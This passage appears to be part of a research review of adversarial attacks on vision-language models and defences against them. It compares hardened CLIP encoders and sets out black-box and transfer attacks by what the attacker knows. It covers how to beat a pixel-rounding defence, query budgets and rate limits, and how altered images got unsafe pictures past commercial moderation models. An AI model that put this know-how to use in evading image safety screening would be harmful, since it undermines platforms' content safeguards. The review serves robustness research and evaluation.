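On classification, both methods improved on FARE by only one or two points under attack. The training data seem to matter more. On the STL-10 dataset at 4/255, FARE scored 74.4 per cent in one study and 55.9 in the other, probably because Wang and colleagues trained every method on COCO, which is much smaller than ImageNet.

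The most recent method, TRAG, from October, changes how the loss measures an embedding's movement. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) note in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that FARE penalises movement equally in every direction, although some directions matter more to meaning than others. TRAG slightly varies the word embeddings of each class name and records the directions in which the text encoder's output moves. It then penalises the image embedding more for moving in those directions.

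With two dimensions, for example, the weights might be 1.5 and 0.5. The penalty for a movement of 0.2 would then be 1.5 × 0.2² = 0.06 in the important direction and 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 in the other. With equal weights, it would be 0.04 in both.

On a small CLIP encoder trained and attacked at 2/255, TRAG averaged 59.6 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 35.1 under attack, over 16 datasets. The best earlier averages were 57.1 on unaltered images, from FARE, and 33.6 under attack, from AGFT, a method from the same group as TRAG. These averages include ImageNet, whose labels TRAG used in training. On the other 15 datasets, TRAG's lead shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7 points on unaltered images and from 1.5 to 1.0 under attack. With the larger encoder that LLaVA uses, TRAG averaged 70.8 per cent on unaltered images and 49.5 under attack.

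### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can stop an existing attack without making the model safer. Suppose a service rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and ordinary PGD fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then change pixels by enough to reach the next multiple. A defence therefore needs testing by someone who knows how it works and tries to defeat it. The diffusion cleaning that stopped most M-Attack-V2 images on commercial models has not passed such a test.

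Adversarial fine-tuning puts the whole defence in the model's weights, so an attacker with white-box access to the hardened model already knows the defence. All the fine-tuning studies here used white-box attacks on the hardened model, but it is still unclear whether those attacks were strong enough to test it properly.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the most thorough tests. They used an ensemble attack like Malik and colleagues' and added targeted attacks for questions. They also needed to test with 10,000 steps, because the targeted attack was much less successful with 500.

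The later results are less certain:

- Nguyen and colleagues describe their attacks on LLaVA as adaptive. But their figures for TeCoA and FARE match those from 2024 to the last decimal, so they probably copied them. CARE may have faced a somewhat different attack on different images, which makes its four-point lead over FARE on VQAv2 uncertain.
- In Wang and colleagues' tests, LLaVA with the original encoder still answered 7.7 per cent of VQAv2 questions at 2/255, compared with 2.9 per cent in the 2024 tests, so their attack was probably a little weaker. One example in the paper could be read as using images computed on the original LLaVA. The main results can't have come from such images, which do hardly any harm to a hardened model.
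- Cui and colleagues ran their attacks on classification for only 20 steps. When they put a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 into LLaVA, it kept 48.1 per cent accuracy on VQAv2 under APGD and 50.7 per cent under an ensemble attack that should have been stronger. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 34.9 per cent for the same method at the same budget. The accuracy that Cui and colleagues report for LLaVA under attack is therefore probably too high for every encoder, including TRAG's.

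The budgets were also small. Attacks on commercial models usually allow 16/255, four times the largest budget in most of these tests. The exception is a test in which Schlarmann and colleagues used images meant to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was unaltered, 24 at 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. With FARE, it complied with 13, 15 and 23. The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

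### Attacks that also change the text

Making the image encoder robust does little to protect against changes to the text. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, therefore trained both of CLIP's encoders. Their method, MMCoA, uses two equally weighted losses. One matches altered images to the original text, and the other matches original images to altered text. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after training on ImageNet, with an image perturbation budget of 1/255 and one replaced token.

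| Model | No attack | Image changed | Text changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

TeCoA protected the model from image changes but hardly at all from text changes. MMCoA helped with both, although another table in the paper gives 22.9 per cent instead of 30.0 for what seems to be the same test. Most of this protection did not carry over to new categories. When both image and text were changed, MMCoA averaged 21.9 per cent and TeCoA 20.5 on 14 datasets not used in training.

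The text attack is also an unusual threat in classification, because it mostly replaces the class name, which the system's owner normally writes. It is more realistic in retrieval, where captions can come from outsiders. Cui and colleagues tested TRAG on caption retrieval with Flickr30K, scoring it by the average of how often a correct caption ranked first and how often one ranked in the top ten. The score was 89.2 per cent without an attack, 73.7 with images altered at 2/255, and 54.2 with text altered by BERT-ATTACK. TRAG leaves the text encoder unchanged, and altering the text lowered the score more than altering the images.

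### The cost in accuracy and computing

Hardened encoders are usually less accurate on unaltered images, and the drop varies greatly between tasks. CARE's accuracy on Caltech-101, which contains everyday objects, was 82.7 per cent, close to the original CLIP's 83.3. On satellite images from EuroSAT it fell from 62.6 to 25.0 per cent, and on aircraft types from 31.8 to 14.0. On ImageNet, whose labels CARE used in training, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 78.1 per cent.

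Using the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 in LLaVA lowered the model's accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, from 37.1 to 27.6 per cent. Its score on POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if an object is in a picture, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

A developer can preserve more accuracy by training with a smaller perturbation budget. FARE trained at 2/255 averaged 67.0 per cent on unaltered images from 13 unseen datasets, six points more than the model trained at 4/255. But under attack at 4/255 it scored 20.5 per cent, 12 points less than that model.

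Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that FARE takes about 0.2 per cent of the computation that went into training CLIP. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, FARE took 50 hours and 25 GB of graphics memory, while CARE took 83 hours and 53 GB. A hardened encoder is the same size as the original, so running it takes no extra computation.

### Hard photographs and ordinary damage

A model trained to resist small pixel changes may do worse on images that are difficult for other reasons. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six hardened CLIP encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. The hardened encoders averaged 34.2 per cent, less than the standard CLIP models, on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that people mostly recognise but an older classifier gets wrong. They also did worse than the standard models, averaging 31.6 per cent,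 on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker with the wrong name.

Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning can amplify such weaknesses. Their similar results for both groups on ordinary ImageNet photographs support this conclusion. But hardened encoders also lose accuracy on many other datasets, so the drop on hard photographs may be part of a general loss of accuracy.

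Ordinary image damage is also a separate problem. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models under 133 settings of image damage, such as blur, noise, compression and rotation. None of the models was robustly trained, so the results don't show whether adversarial fine-tuning would help. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for nine of the models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

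| Change to the image | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 points |
| Mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels | 8.1 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |
| Image turned upside down | 10.3 points |

Models often performed well under strong noise and compression but badly when the position or shape of objects changed. Molmo2-8B had the largest drop, losing 33.9 points as its accuracy fell from 88.4 to 54.5 per cent. It scored 40.0 per cent without any image, so even the most damaging change left it with some useful information from the picture.

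Saxena and colleagues tested every model on the same kinds of image damage. Deliberate attacks can do much more harm with much smaller changes, because the attacker searches for the pixel changes that make one model fail. At 4/255, such attacks left the original LLaVA with no correct answers on VQAv2.

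## The attacks compared by what the attacker must know

VLAttack and O-Attack both count as black-box attacks, but they assume the attacker has very different access. VLAttack requires the public model that the victim model's developer started from, as well as the victim model's answers, while O-Attack requires neither. Three recent surveys sort attacks by what the attacker knows, but they define "black-box" differently.

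In a February 2025 survey, Dai and colleagues sort attacks mainly by goal. They class making a model give false information as "camouflage", which they distinguish from jailbreaks and from "exploitation" attacks that raise the cost of running a model. They separately define white-, grey- and black-box attackers, and divide black-box attacks into those that query the victim and those that use a surrogate. VLAttack does both. Dai and colleagues also use "black-box" for models whose developers keep the components secret. Their table of victims marks GPT-4V and Gemini as black-box, but not LLaVA or MiniGPT-4. By that definition, Zhao and colleagues attacked no black-box models in their 2023 evaluation, because all six victims were open.

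*A Survey of Recent Advances in Adversarial Attack and Defense*, a November 2025 preprint, sorts attacks by the attacker's access, whether people can see the change, what kind of task the model learned, and how the model is built. The survey first describes a black-box attacker as someone who tries inputs on the model and adjusts them according to its output. That description fits the query stage of the 2023 evaluation but not O-Attack, which gets no output from the victim model while computing the image. A later paragraph adds transfer attacks to the definition.

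*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, March 2026) also sorts attacks by goal and treats the attacker's knowledge as a separate dimension. The survey tabulates 65 works: 36 black-box, 16 white-box, four grey-box and nine that cover more than one setting.

All three surveys call an attack grey-box if the attacker has partial knowledge of the victim model. By that definition VLAttack is grey-box, because its attacker knows most or all of the victim's architecture. But Yin and colleagues call it black-box. Jain and colleagues also list it as black-box, although they define a black-box attacker as one without access to the architecture.

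The surveys also differ on how much black-box research there is. The November preprint calls black-box attacks on vision-language models less explored, but they are the largest group in the March survey. The difference may come from which papers each survey covers. Jain and colleagues include jailbreaks and data poisoning but accept only peer-reviewed work on models built around a language model. They apply these rules inconsistently. Their table includes VLAttack, even though some of the models it attacks, such as ViLT and CLIP, contain no large language model. It omits AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, although Nie and colleagues list all three as 2025 conference papers. The counts from Jain and colleagues are therefore only a rough guide to what researchers have studied.

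### Checking one entry

In the 2023 evaluation, Zhao and colleagues do not let the attacker change the text. The March survey nevertheless lists the evaluation under "Image + Text" in its "Target Modalities" column, which a reader would probably take to mean that the attacker changes both.

Reading the column as a record of what the victim takes as input doesn't explain its entries either. The study of Google's Bard by Dong and colleagues and Chain of Attack both appear under "Image", though their victims also take a question. All three papers alter only the image, so they should have the same entry on either reading. Another work, on hidden backdoors in image encoders, appears twice, as a grey-box attack on "Image" and as a white-box attack on "Image + Text". The column seems to have no consistent meaning, and readers can't use it to learn which inputs an attacker may change.

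The survey is also unreliable on other details of the same papers. One of its tables lists the 2023 evaluation as both grey-box and black-box, and another lists it as black-box only. Grey-box is defensible, since the attacker may have had the image encoder of one victim model, UniDiffuser. The survey gives the evaluation's result as "High Success Rate", without a number, probably because Zhao and colleagues reported CLIP scores. For VLAttack, it gives success rates of up to 93.5 per cent, but Yin and colleagues report 95.61 per cent on one dataset.

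Surveys like these help readers find papers and see which settings researchers have neglected, such as attacks through audio. They can't be used to determine which attack is stronger, because the success rates they list are defined differently. To find out what an attacker knew, one has to read the original paper.

### Nine attacks side by side

The table shows what each attack requires the attacker to know. "No" means the method works without that information, though the attacker may have had it in some experiments.

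| Attack | Victim's weights | Victim's architecture or public version | Task or question | Queries to the victim | What the answers reveal | Inputs changed | Goal | Image budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | Yes | Yes | Paired text; also the task in some tests | None needed | – | Image and one token | Untargeted | 2/255 |
| VLAttack | No | Public version, with most or all of the architecture | The question | Depends on the text candidates | Whether the answer changed; perhaps scores | Image and one word | Untargeted | 16/255, or 4/255 for referring expressions |
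| Set-level Guidance Attack | No | No | The image's captions | 0 | – | Image and one word | Untargeted | 2/255 |
| HQA-VLAttack | No | No | The image's captions | 0 | – | Image and one word | Untargeted | 2/255 |
| Zhao and colleagues, transfer only | No | No | No | 0 | – | Image | Targeted | 8/255 |
| Zhao and colleagues, with queries | No | No | The question | About 800 | Text of the reply | Image | Targeted | 8/255 |
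| O-Attack | No | No | No | 0 | – | Image | Targeted | 16/255; also 8 and 12 |
| VISTA, questions to an open model | No | No | No | 0 | – | Image | Targeted | 16/255; also 4 and 8 in the other form |
| VISTA, questions to the victim | No | No | No | 121 | Text of the reply | Image | Targeted | 16/255; also 4 and 8 |

VLAttack is the only untargeted attack in the table that queries the victim, and the only one with a budget of 16/255. It also uses the victim's public version, so its success rates alone don't show how much each of these advantages contributes.

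Attacks that require no information about the victim are sometimes tested using models related to it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VISTA on five open models, using the form of the attack that doesn't query the victim. Its success rate was 81 per cent on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 53 to 73 per cent on the others. One of VISTA's eight surrogates is the CLIP ViT-L encoder for 336-pixel images, which LLaVA-1.5 also uses. Two of the other victims were older relatives of Qwen3-VL, the open model that answered the attacker's questions.

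### Query costs

The number of queries VLAttack makes depends on how many altered questions pass its check for similar meaning. If *n* of them pass, Yin and colleagues' algorithm makes at most

1 + *n* + 2 · min(*n*, 20)

queries per image. It tests the altered image once and each new question once with the original image. It then tests up to 20 questions twice more, before and after changing the image further.

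| Text candidates | Most queries VLAttack can make |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 |
| 20 | 61 |
| 60 | 101 |
| 200 | 241 |

If BERT-ATTACK must rank the words by their effect on the victim model, that adds about one query per word. Liu and colleagues let BERT propose ten substitutes per word in their attack. With that setting, a six-word question would give VLAttack at most 60 candidates, or a little over 100 queries. VLAttack would need about 760 candidates to reach the 800 queries of the 2023 evaluation.

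For short questions, this weakens Liu and colleagues' main objection to VLAttack, which is that it uses too many queries to be practical. The objection would hold for longer texts, and Yin and colleagues themselves warn that the list of candidates can be long.

VISTA uses a number of questions fixed in advance. The attacker makes 40 copies of the picture, each with a grey patch in a different place, and asks three questions about each copy. One more question about the original picture brings the total to 121. In tests where the open model answered, leaving out one of the three questions cut the total to 81 and lowered the success rate by only two or three points on each commercial victim.

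At the per-query prices Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid, 800 queries would cost $1.02 to $1.41 per image, compared with $0.15 to $0.21 for VISTA. Time might matter more than money to someone who wants to alter many images, since the 800-query attack took 20 minutes per image and VISTA took nine.

The kind of query also affects how easily a service could notice the attack. The 2023 method sends hundreds of copies of one picture, each with slightly different noise. VISTA sends 40 copies with grey patches, and two of its three questions steer the model towards the target. In its text stage, VLAttack sends the original picture with one word of the question changed each time, which could look like a user rephrasing a question.

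### Three meanings of "black-box"

Authors call eight of the nine attacks in the table black-box, but those attacks rest on at least three different assumptions about the attacker:

- The attacker has the public version of the victim and can see the victim's answers. Only VLAttack assumes this.
- The attacker has other public models and sees no answers. This covers the two retrieval attacks, O-Attack, the transfer attack from the 2023 evaluation and the form of VISTA that questions an open model.
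- The attacker has other public models and can question the victim many times. The 2023 query attack and the other form of VISTA assume this.

Several papers present their own assumption about what the attacker knows as the realistic one. Yin and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic and consider it more realistic that the attacker has only the public pre-trained model. Liu and colleagues consider transfer attacks especially suited to the real world because they need no queries, and Nie and colleagues also describe them as closer to real threats. Each of these assumptions is realistic for some systems and not for others.

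VLAttack was designed for the case where a company fine-tunes an open model. The attacker must find out or guess which public model the company used. To use the whole method, the attacker must also be able to query the company's service.

VLAttack assumes that fine-tuning changes all the weights, but companies often adapt large models without retraining every weight. Jain and colleagues mention adapters, small modules that developers train instead of the whole model. If the image encoder is unchanged, the attacker has an exact copy of it and can use that copy to compute the adversarial image, as Mei and colleagues did with the encoder inside LLaVA. If the company runs the open model unchanged, white-box attacks apply directly.

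An attacker targeting a closed commercial service doesn't know the model's encoder and may see no useful answers. Suppose someone wants to post a banned picture on a platform that screens uploads with a commercial model. The uploader chooses the picture, but the platform writes the question the model is asked, and the uploader may learn only whether the picture stayed up.

O-Attack suits this case because it needs neither the question nor the replies. Nie and colleagues tested it on unsafe pictures in four categories, including violence and illegal activity. On average, GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3 per cent of the original pictures as unsafe and 9.1 per cent of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent.

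If a service answers 50 questions about pictures per user per day, an attacker with one account would need 16 days per image for the 2023 query attack, three days for VISTA, and up to three days for VLAttack with 60 text candidates. Using several accounts would shorten the wait. The limit would not stop attacks that need no queries, including the open-model form of VISTA.

The two retrieval attacks are harder to match to a real situation. They change both the image and the text, as a seller could when uploading a picture and description to a shopping site. But Liu and colleagues define success for an attacker who has altered every caption in the collection. When the search runs from text to images, the attacker has also altered the query, which a user would normally type. The reported rates are therefore a poor guide to what one dishonest seller could achieve.

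### Comparisons between unequal attackers

Papers often compare a new attack with older ones that worked under tighter limits. Yin and colleagues report that VLAttack beat the best other method on OFA by an average of 30.84 points. That figure matches the average lead over the best older image attack on each dataset, but Co-Attack beat those image attacks on three of the five datasets. Including Co-Attack lowers the average lead to 25.2 points.

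Even the 30.84-point gap between VLAttack and the image attacks compares unequal attackers, because VLAttack could also change the question and see the victim's answers. VLAttack's image stage, which could do neither, led the same image attacks by 14.1 points, so less than half of the gap comes from comparing equal attackers.

An attack's label can also be misleading when researchers use the attack in a new setting. Liu and colleagues describe Co-Attack as white-box and BERT-ATTACK as query-based, but in their transfer tests both attacks used a surrogate model and had no access to the victim's weights or answers. Co-Attack's low transfer rates therefore don't show how well it works with the white-box access it was designed for. With that access, when ALBEF was both surrogate and victim, Co-Attack succeeded on 77.2 per cent of images and HQA-VLAttack on 99.8 per cent.

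O-Attack's comparisons are not all equally fair, because the attacks used different numbers of surrogates. O-Attack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack each used three. M-Attack-V2 used four and MPCAttack five, which makes O-Attack's lead over them more impressive. Chain of Attack used only one, which put it at a disadvantage.

Unlike M-Attack-V2, O-Attack also used descriptions of the original and target pictures written by a GPT model. Without that text, O-Attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81.4 to 64.2 per cent, below the 69.2 per cent of M-Attack-V2. Any attacker could obtain such descriptions, so using them does not make O-Attack's threat model less realistic. But the result suggests that O-Attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 depends on the extra text.

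Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried to make one comparison fair by giving VISTA and the 2023 query attack 121 queries each. VISTA succeeded on 70 to 97 per cent of images, depending on the victim, and the older attack succeeded on at most 1 per cent. They conclude that greater access to the victim does not explain VISTA's advantage.

That conclusion is right, but the two attacks didn't have equal resources. VISTA used eight surrogate models, while the older attack used one. VISTA also did nearly as well without querying the victims, so most of its success can't have come from their answers. If the older attack kept its eight steps, it had about 15 queries per step instead of the 100 it was designed to use. The test therefore doesn't show which method makes better use of a victim's answers.

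Few experiments change one thing the attacker knows and keep the rest of the attack the same. The two forms of VISTA come close, since they differ mainly in which model answers the questions. Using the victim's own answers improved the attack by four to six points. In a similar test, VQAttack succeeded about two to three times as often when the attacker had the public model the victim came from. Knowing which public model that is may therefore help an attacker much more than questioning the victim. But the two experiments used different kinds of victims and different goals, and nobody has tested both advantages in the same experiment.
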